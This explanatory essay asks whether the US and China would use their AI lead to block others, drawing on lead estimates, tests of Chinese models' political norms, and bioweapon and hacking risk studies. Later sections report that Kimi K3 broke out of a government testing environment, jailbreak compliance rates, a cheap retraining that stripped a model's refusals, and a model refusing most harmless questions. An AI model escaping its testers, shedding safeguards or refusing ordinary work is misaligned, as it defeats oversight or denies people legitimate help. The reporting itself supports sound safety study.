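# Why the United States and China might use their AI lead to stop others from building AI

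## The two leaders and the argument that they will block others

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and each government has reasons to keep comparable systems out of other hands. One reason is terrorism, because a small group with a powerful system might break into computer networks or make a weapon that it could not have made alone. Another is hegemony, a state's position as the strongest power in its region or in the world, able to set rules that others follow. Denial means any measure to stop or delay another party's AI development, from export rules to sabotage. How much denial either country can manage depends a good deal on the size of its lead, and published estimates of that lead differ.

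An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program does its tasks well. This takes a great deal of processing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and shut out a customer. Most leading Chinese companies publish their weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on a private machine and alter them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that users can also strip out the safety controls.

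Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. It doesn't require access to the weights, so anyone who can query a closed model can copy some of its abilities. Researchers at the firm Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be a distillation of two American models. Z.ai did not respond, and the claim remains unproven. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It is still hypothetical, although since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for advanced AI in general.

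Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. China comes second, and the rest of the world is far behind. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world bipolar and counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese companies range from giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

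The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope for an advantage in some part of the business, such as chips, energy or talent. Segal doubts that they could ever catch up if advanced models start to speed up AI research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. They guess that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused, and that the next actor after China would need a couple of years.

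### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead over China range from two months to about nine. Some of that difference is real disagreement, but more of it comes from people measuring different things.

Epoch AI's estimates of the gap depend heavily on the method. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. That date was, on average, four months earlier. The standard is lenient, because the open model only has to score higher in at least 5 per cent of statistical re-runs of the data. If it must have the higher score outright, the average gap is six months. Both figures compare open models with closed ones. When Epoch AI compares the two countries instead, Chinese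 models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tests the hacking ability of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. A harder exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that exercise GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for the open models of early and mid 2025. It cautions that the new results cover only hacking and don't predict whether open models will repeat the big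 jumps in hacking skill that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart within the standards agency NIST, tests more broadly and finds somewhat larger gaps. In May 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to a summary by Signal and Syntax. In July it judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of about six months.

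A follower can be only a few months behind the leader and still be much less capable if the leader has just made a jump. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, level with an American model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was in a similar position. It is the subject of NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. For a government worried about what a rival can do today, the difference in score may matter more than the time lag.

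There are also reasons to think the shorter figures are too short. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and Epoch AI suspects that the makers of open models do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on public and private tests, finds that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Release dates also make the American lead look too short. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the American lead.

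The shortest estimate comes from Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, which says the gap has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two to three but gives no method. Graylin cites usage data from April 2026, when four of the six most popular models on one large platform were Chinese, and says that the models Chinese companies launched around the Lunar New Year came within a few per cent of the leading American ones. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) likewise reports a gap of around 3 per cent. But these percentages can't be converted into months, because a 3 per cent gap may take a few weeks to close on an easy test and a year on a hard one. Popularity is no better a guide, because customers also care about price, and Graylin puts Chinese prices at about a tenth of American ones.

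The test-based studies measure how old the American model is that China can now match, whereas MIRI's six months is Scher and colleagues' estimate of how long China would need to catch up if America stood still. The two figures agree only if China keeps up its speed once America stops, and ChinaTalk argues that it would not. On this account, Chinese companies save effort by distilling American models, buying training data after the price has dropped, and adopting methods that others have already proven. Without these advantages, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates a gap of one to two years from America's larger stock of compute alone. Graylin is sceptical that copying explains so much, given that researchers in China publish over 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. If ChinaTalk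 is right, though, a leader could roughly double its lead by preventing followers from copying its work. This may have begun. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

Studies that state their method support a US lead over China of perhaps six to eight months in general ability. The lead is smaller on some hacking tasks and larger if unreleased models count. The evidence that China is a couple of years ahead of everyone else is much weaker. Scher and colleagues mention that gap in passing, and none of the test-based studies above estimates how far behind any third country is.

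### The argument for blocking

Writers on AI policy tend to give the argument for denial in pieces. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Advanced AI confers great power to harm or to dominate.
2. A system built by others may serve ends that the leader rejects.
3. The leader's security therefore gives it a reason to prevent such systems.
4. Its lead gives it the means to prevent them.
5. Blocking costs less than the loss it averts.

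Therefore, the leader will block.

The claim about power to harm has decent support, at least for hacking, where AISI has seen closed models improve very quickly. The claim about power to dominate is more doubtful. Graylin points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and thinks any advantage in software will be shorter. If so, no country can count on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

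People worry about other builders for different reasons. The concern in Astral Codex Ten is that dictators could gain control of superintelligence, so it matters a great deal who builds it first. For Scher and colleagues, it hardly matters who is first, because nobody yet knows how to make such a system share human goals, and one built in California could kill everyone just as surely as one built in Beijing. Their argument supports stopping at home as much as it supports blocking others, so a leader that accepts premise 2 on these grounds and keeps building is being inconsistent.

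Most of the difficulty lies in premise 5. Suppose a loss *L* has probability *p* without blocking, and blocking lowers that probability to *q* at a cost *C*. Blocking is then worthwhile if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. Advocates of denial usually emphasize *L*. Scher and colleagues, for instance, hold that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and with a loss that size almost any cost looks acceptable. But the difference between *p* and *q* matters just as much. If blocking only delays a rival by some months, *q* may end up very close to *p* unless the leader uses those months to prepare. Blocking also has a significant cost. Graylin argues that denial has hurried China towards developing its own chips and will leave Washington with less leverage later. Premise 5 therefore depends heavily on premise 4, because having some means to block is not enough if those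 means do not change the outcome.

### Whom a leader might block

How good the means are depends on the target, and "others" covers three quite different targets.

The argument that one leader will block the other applies only to the United States, because China is behind and has no lead to use. The US lead is just six to eight months, and China has a large AI industry and ways to retaliate.

All other countries are much easier to block, because they are further behind and most of them depend on one of the two leaders for models or chips. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring other potential developers into an agreement or suppress their work enough to remove the threat. Segal notes that the big AI companies could also cut weaker states off from data, compute or models themselves in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

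The remaining targets are companies and non-state groups. A lead in building models is of little direct use against a terrorist group, which can download an open-weight model instead of training its own. AISI stresses that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. The relevant lag is then between closed and open models, which is four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests. AISI treats that interval as time for defenders to prepare. To keep the models from such groups, a government would have to stop companies from publishing them. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so an American policy against terrorists can turn into a policy against Chinese companies.

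Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the leader has a security incentive to block others, not that it will do so. A government would have to adopt and enforce a blocking policy, and governments have other aims and face lobbying. David Sacks, until recently the White House official in charge of AI, said that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counted. Yet Astral Codex Ten describes him as instrumental in efforts to dismantle the export controls that protect the lead. Whatever Beijing's incentives, Chinese companies have been giving their models away for business reasons. Alibaba does so to sell cloud services, by Graylin's account, and DeepSeek does so to attract researchers.

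Policy can also go further than the incentive warrants. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In practice, they seemed to treat a larger lead as always better. Qian argues that officials respond to how threatening China seems, and only loosely to test results, which have consistently shown China months behind. If Qian is right, a wider lead would not by itself make officials feel they could stop blocking others.

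## What it means for an AI system to have non-aligned values

Premise 2 of the argument for blocking is that an AI system built by others may serve ends the leading country rejects. Writers often call this "non-aligned values", but the phrase covers three separate problems, and a government would deal with each differently.

An uncontrolled system does not do what its builders intend, which researchers usually call misalignment. A system in hostile hands does what its builder or user wants, but that person or state is an enemy. A system with foreign norms reflects the political values of another society, such as how far people may criticise the government, and it can do so even when a friendly user runs it for a harmless purpose.

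These problems don't always occur together, and they call for different responses. If a hacker strips the safety controls from an American model, the user is hostile but the model still has American norms. An American bank running a Chinese model is a friendly user of a model with foreign norms. An uncontrolled system calls for better engineering, or for not building it at all. Hostile users are a reason to restrict access, and a company worried about foreign norms can retrain the model or choose another.

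It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is out of its builders' control or doing what they trained it to do. *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026) describes a study in which researchers tried to extract information about censored political subjects from two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2. A model that hides such information looks like an uncontrolled system deceiving its user. But Chinese law requires companies to restrict answers on these subjects, so the companies may have trained the models to hide it.

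"Non-aligned" means something different when applied to countries. It is a Cold War term for states that belong to neither bloc. A model from such a country could be well controlled, friendly to both the United States and China, and politically bland.

### How governments put values into AI

Chinese law has required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023, when the Interim Measures on generative AI took effect. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains how the rule works. Article 4 of the measures also forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion, it must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies did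 this for 238 services in 2024. The regulator also audits how models answer sensitive political questions, and in a campaign from April to July 2025 it had companies tighten their filters.

Some of the pressure comes from researchers. China Media Project (2025) describes two tests, C-Eval and CMMLU, that Chinese developers routinely cite. Among many other subjects, the tests cover the correct way to discuss China's political system. University researchers seem to have written them without the regulator's involvement.

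The United States does much less, mostly through its own purchasing. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for tests of how closely Chinese models follow state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. That month he also signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, though companies can still sell other models to everyone else.

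The order assumes that a model can be neutral. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In late 2024 they asked 19 models, in up to six languages each, to describe 3,991 political figures, then had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. The ratings varied with the language and with the region the model came from. American models also differed among themselves on progressive values, so they don't share a single position that could be called neutral.

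### How far Chinese models follow the Party

The Action Plan told CAISI, the US testing centre, to evaluate Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The underlying rates are less striking than that ratio. On one set of questions, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 went along with such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones.

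Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, and the rates in Spanish and Arabic were minimal. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these figures can't be compared with those in its DeepSeek report.

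The choice of questions matters a great deal. When the German company Aleph Alpha tested 967 topics that Chinese models tend to avoid, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17 to 41 per cent of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

Pan and Xu tried to find out whether regulation explains such answers. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, most of them from 2023, and repeated each 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

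The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or different customers cannot fully explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was based on a version released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the censorship, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish a cause.

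Chinese models seem to answer broader moral questions rather like Americans do. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that people in both countries had already answered. One measures how much weight a person gives to values such as care, loyalty and authority. The other asks whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. After standardising each set of answers, they compared a model's answers with a person's using cosine similarity, which here equals the correlation. A score of 1 means the same pattern of answers and 0 means no relation.

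All the models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese. On the second questionnaire, their similarity to American participants was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese participants. That gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, barely changed this pattern. Haslett and colleagues speculate that the reasons are the large share of English in training data, training methods designed in America, and distillation from American models.

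Buyl and colleagues point out, however, that questionnaires may be a poor guide to ordinary use. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, found that forcing a yes or no answer sometimes changed the results substantially, so it relied mainly on hundreds of open questions, put to current models from several countries. Chinese models leaned further towards Beijing when asked in Chinese, and generally less so when told that they were working for a US company. Apart from DeepSeek's latest model, the recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer, but they often endorsed the official position instead. Among the exceptions was Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, which answered yes when asked in English whether China violates human rights, and listed the evidence.

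A model's output can also favour Beijing without repeating a Party slogan. Colville reports in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* that Alibaba's models tend towards "positive messaging" about China for foreign audiences. Ozerov found that official Chinese terms for Taiwan appeared in routine tasks, even in the output of OpenAI's latest image model.

Researchers disagree about how well these norms persist when someone else adapts a model. The American company CTGT distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the new model acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, although the DeepSeek model had claimed there was no evidence of it. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which censorship did pass from DeepSeek's R1 to models distilled from it. Ozerov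 found that some retrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen leaned less towards Beijing, but the original lean could still appear.

Chinese models reflect Communist Party norms on a limited set of political subjects, most strongly when used in Chinese. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that they have a Chinese moral outlook on all subjects.

### Drexel's three models of competition

*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes three ways the rivalry might decide whose values AI carries. In "breakaway dominance", one country pulls so far ahead that its values spread along with its power, as Britain's did after the industrial revolution. In "encoded values", builders put their values into their products, and the contest is over whose products the world adopts. In "emergent control regimes", the rivals gradually work out shared rules, as the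 United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons. Drexel thinks Washington concentrates too much on breakaway dominance and neglects the other two.

Stopping others from building AI would have a different aim in each case. A country hoping to pull far ahead mainly needs to slow its closest rival. A country worried about encoded values needs to stop the rival's products from spreading, and may be glad if a friendly third country builds its own AI. Under a control regime, the two rivals might agree to keep all newcomers out.

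Drexel and an analyst at the Lowy Institute doubt that either country will break away, because Chinese companies trail by only months. Their argument is good as long as progress stays fairly steady. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could become permanent. Drexel concedes that this would fit the breakaway model, but he considers it unlikely.

Drexel also argues that values do not spread by themselves. His example is the internet, which American engineers designed to be open and which China turned into a tool of censorship. But the survey results of Haslett and colleagues suggest that American moral attitudes spread into Chinese models without any plan in Washington, and despite a Chinese rule meant to produce different ones. This happened without a breakaway, however, and the Chinese state could still impose its own line on the subjects it cared about most.

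The encoded-values model fits China's regulations and the refusals that Pan and Xu recorded. Its weak point is the effect on users. Semafor reports that US officials' bigger fear is that wide use of Chinese models could slowly shift American society toward Beijing's worldview. The tests above measure what models write, but none measures whether reading it changes people's minds.

Nuclear weapons provide a precedent for control regimes. The United States and the Soviet Union both came to want to stop proliferation while they were still in an arms race, so shared values were not necessary. There is much less precedent for AI. Drexel's main example is an American-led declaration on the military use of AI, which is far weaker than a nonproliferation treaty.

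### Three imaginary systems

If a Chinese company built a leading model with thoroughly liberal values, Washington would probably still want it blocked. It could no longer complain about propaganda, but it would still face a powerful system whose makers answer to Beijing. It would also still worry about hidden backdoors, although Semafor notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of any. Real Chinese models already partly fit this description. They share American moral attitudes on the two surveys, yet the US Commerce Secretary still called DeepSeek's models "adversary AI".

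Beijing would want to keep this model from the Chinese public, because a service that argued for multi-party democracy would break the 2023 rules. Beijing might not mind foreigners using the model. It has not stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3 Flash, whatever that model tells English speakers about human rights.

If a French company built an equally capable model that was perfectly loyal to France, the model would be under control and its builder would be an American ally. Its norms would hardly trouble Washington either, since Buyl and colleagues found strongly correlated results in English and French. But the model would help France against the United States in a dispute over trade or defence, and spies might steal it. Washington would therefore have some reason to want it blocked, mainly if it wanted to remain the dominant power, but blocking an ally would have serious drawbacks. Washington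 seems more likely to press France for strict security and a say in how the model is used.

Neither Washington nor Beijing would decide whether to stop a French model based on its answers about free speech. Beijing would dislike the model's politics and could keep it out of China, as it has done with ChatGPT since 2023. But it might welcome the model abroad if it made other countries less dependent on American companies. If France shared the model with the American military, Beijing would have a strong reason to want it stopped.

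In the last case, an American model escapes its makers' control. Both governments would want it stopped, even if it still gave liberal answers about Taiwan. Beijing would also find it hard to tell whether the model was acting alone or on Washington's orders, so it might treat an accident as an attack.

Small incidents of this kind show that the problem is not specific to one country's models. Kimi K3 broke out of a British government testing environment, according to the security company Frontier Security, and The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) mentions similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Breaking out of a test is still far from a lasting escape.

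Some Chinese experts say that the danger is shared. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the *People's Daily* in January 2026 that current safety methods will probably fail with superintelligent AI. Colville reports that Zeng called on countries to work together and slow the race. Chinese state media are less even-handed. When a study in *Nature* found that a small set of harmful training examples could make models behave dangerously on unrelated subjects, state outlets implied that the researchers had tested only Western models. Colville points out that one of the two main models tested was Alibaba's Qwen-2.5.

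### Whether values matter to the case for blocking

One objection to premise 2, suggested by the Chinese and French cases, is that states may simply fear a powerful capability in someone else's hands, whatever its values. CAISI's recent publications fit this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers ability and cost but gives no results on Party narratives, and the assessment of Kimi K3 that NIST published in July 2026 was about hacking. CAISI may have run other tests without publishing them, but it has chosen to report on what the strongest Chinese models can do. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* gives a practical reason to focus on capability: users can strip out both the propaganda and the safety controls, and the model would still be useful to a hacker.

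An official or executive who invokes Chinese values may have a sincere fear, a commercial interest, or both. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate in 2018, after a privacy scandal, that regulation would help Chinese competitors.

But the objection goes too far, because values do affect whom Washington trusts with a capability. In the inequality from the previous section, capability mostly determines *L*, the size of the possible loss, while values help determine *p*, its probability. Washington would put *p* much lower for France than for China even if the two had identical models. The relevant values are those of the government that controls the model, and a chatbot's opinions are at best weak evidence of them.

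This difference in trust matters less as *L* grows, because even a small probability of an enormous loss may justify blocking. Few people worry about Norway, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars it from building a bomb just as it bars Iran.

Trust in an AI system also depends on who is judging it. American companies such as Anthropic warn that AI led by authoritarian states would enable repression. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, written by a citizen of neither country, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under a system loyal to either one. For someone in Brazil or Indonesia, an AI loyal to Washington serves a foreign power, just as one loyal to Beijing does.

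A model's tendencies can also matter for security, though tests for Party narratives may miss them. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave DeepSeek's model more than 400 international crisis scenarios. Its choices resembled those of other models that earlier studies had found prone to escalation. A government that relied on such advice could become more dangerous even if its intentions stayed the same. Since other models share the tendency, this is a reason to be careful with AI advisers in general, not to block Chinese ones in particular.

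Premise 2 is strongest for uncontrolled systems, because a friendly builder offers little protection if its control methods fail. But like Scher and colleagues' argument, this reasoning also counts against building AI at home.

Premise 2 is easier to defend if it means that a system built by others may escape control or be obtained by someone who would use it against the leader. Foreign norms alone are a weak reason to stop another country from building a model, though they are a good reason to choose a different one or to compete for customers.

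## Preventing terrorism as a reason for denial

Almost every government wants to keep terrorists from getting an AI system that could help them make a weapon or shut down a power grid. But nobody knows in advance which owner of a dangerous system will misuse it or let it leak. Supporters of denial therefore argue that each new owner adds a small risk, and that these risks add up as more owners acquire such systems.

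Let *p* be each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. (In the earlier inequality, *p* stood for the chance of the whole loss.) If *n* holders act independently, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The numbers below are illustrative, with *p* set at 0.1 per cent.

| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
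|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

When *p* is this small, the yearly risk depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*, so making every holder ten times safer helps about as much as cutting the number of holders to a tenth. Blocking one more holder reduces the risk less as the capability spreads. An 11th holder adds about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, while the 1,001st adds less than 0.04.

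The risks from different holders are not fully independent. A thousand holders might all run the same model with the same flaw. In the extreme case, either all of them cause a catastrophe in a given year or none do. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 0.1 per cent, instead of 63 per cent if the risks were independent, but a year with any catastrophes has a thousand of them. The expected number is one a year either way. Holders also influence each other. One careless holder can leak the model to hundreds of others, and an attack can inspire imitators or frighten governments into building better defences.

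The calculation also assumes that all holders are equally dangerous. Suppose that 999 of the thousand are universities that would never attack anyone or lose the model, and the other is a violent cult. Denying the model to the universities would then do nothing to prevent terrorism.

### How much AI helps an attacker

Nobody can measure *p* directly, because attacks on this scale are too rare. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and the paper argues that a similar group could do far more damage if AI supplied the missing knowledge. Biological weapons are a particular worry, because a pathogen can multiply after a small release.

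The best public test of whether AI helps novices do the laboratory work needed to build a virus found only weak evidence that it does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study, run in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

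The trial's results don't rule out a real effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were some signs that AI helped. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

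Counting every download as a new holder exaggerates the danger, because in mid-2025 giving a novice an AI model did not usually enable that person to make a virus. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop many real groups. But the models it tested are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also suggest that trained scientists may gain more than novices, because experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. A group with one competent biologist may therefore be a bigger concern than many amateurs.

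According to Hong and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the organisations that call the biological risk one of the most important emerging risks to study. Hendrycks and colleagues write that some models without safeguards already beat experts on virology tests. The trial suggests that such tests overstate how much the models would help a novice in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that the companies are wrong about newer models or more skilled users.

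The evidence on hacking is stronger because a model can carry out an attack itself, without a laboratory. In July 2026, the British and American testing centres tested Kimi K3 on the simulated 32-step network attack that AISI had used on GLM-5.2. According to NIST, K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it for about 20 of the flaws.

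The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers gave K3 its initial access. NIST concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. Shutting down a national power grid would be much harder. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published K3's weights. Anyone with the hardware to run the model can now use this ability.

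Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues would call a browser an easy case, because its makers update it often. Software in power and water systems may go unpatched for years, because operators cannot easily switch the systems off and some of the original suppliers have gone out of business. Better AI could therefore make power stations less safe even while it makes browsers safer.

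### Why refusals matter less once weights are public

Developers try to lower *p* by training their models to refuse dangerous requests. Some users try to get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. When CAISI tried a common jailbreak in September 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8 per cent. NIST describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the comparison.

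That figure no longer describes the best Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. The biology test scored how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct, so it doesn't measure how much they would help a terrorist.

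Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 assessment of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5. The assessment found that K2.5 had similar abilities to GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas with both peaceful and harmful uses, but refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. The researchers then retrained it in about ten hours, using less than $500 of compute. Its refusal rate on standard tests fell from 100 per cent to 5 per cent, and it kept nearly all of its abilities.

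Refusal rates also change quickly between versions, and a high rate is not always good. In *RefusalBench*, a comparison of how models handle biology questions, the later Kimi K2.6 reliably refused clearly dangerous questions but also refused 91 per cent of harmless ones. The American model Grok 4.20 refused the dangerous questions just as reliably, but only 3 per cent of the harmless ones.

For open-weight models, the retraining result matters more than any of these rates because it shows how cheaply users can remove the safeguards. American open-weight models have the same weakness, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the reference models in CAISI's 2025 comparison.

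A company that publishes its model's weights can no longer monitor all users, withdraw the model, or fix a weak safeguard for everyone at once. Each downloaded copy is complete, runs without any connection to the developer, and can be copied again. Deleting the original or changing its licence does not affect these copies. Moonshot published K3 under a custom licence, but that does not stop people who are willing to break it.

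Publication can raise *n* in the calculation, and no later decision can reverse that, whereas a government that delays a release can still allow it a year later. This is a good reason for caution when the evidence is as thin as it is in biology, although delay also keeps honest users from benefiting from the model. An old model may become less dangerous as defenders fix the software flaws it can find, but defences against a new disease usually take much longer.

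### The nonproliferation pillar of *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy that combines deterrence between the great powers, national competitiveness, and nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to new holders. They aim nonproliferation at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. In their view, superpowers can restrain each other with threats, but rogue actors are less predictable, so governments need to limit what these actors can do.

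Hendrycks and colleagues first propose tracking advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from cameras that reveal tampering. A chip could also estimate its location from the time signals take to reach it, and shut down if it had been moved to a forbidden country. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that these features would reduce smuggling without ending it.

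Chip tracking does little against a group that downloads a finished model, because the group needs only enough chips to run it and could rent them. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers. An inspector can confirm that a chip is in the right building without knowing what the customer is doing with it, so cloud companies would also have to check their customers.

Securing a model's weights would more directly keep it from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to limit which employees can access the weights, vet staff more thoroughly and prepare for insiders who might leak a model because of their beliefs. They want security strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups, but not necessarily a superpower's spies, because stopping those could take years and drive away foreign researchers. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any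 model as capable as an expert virologist. They think publishing such a model may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to make biological weapons.

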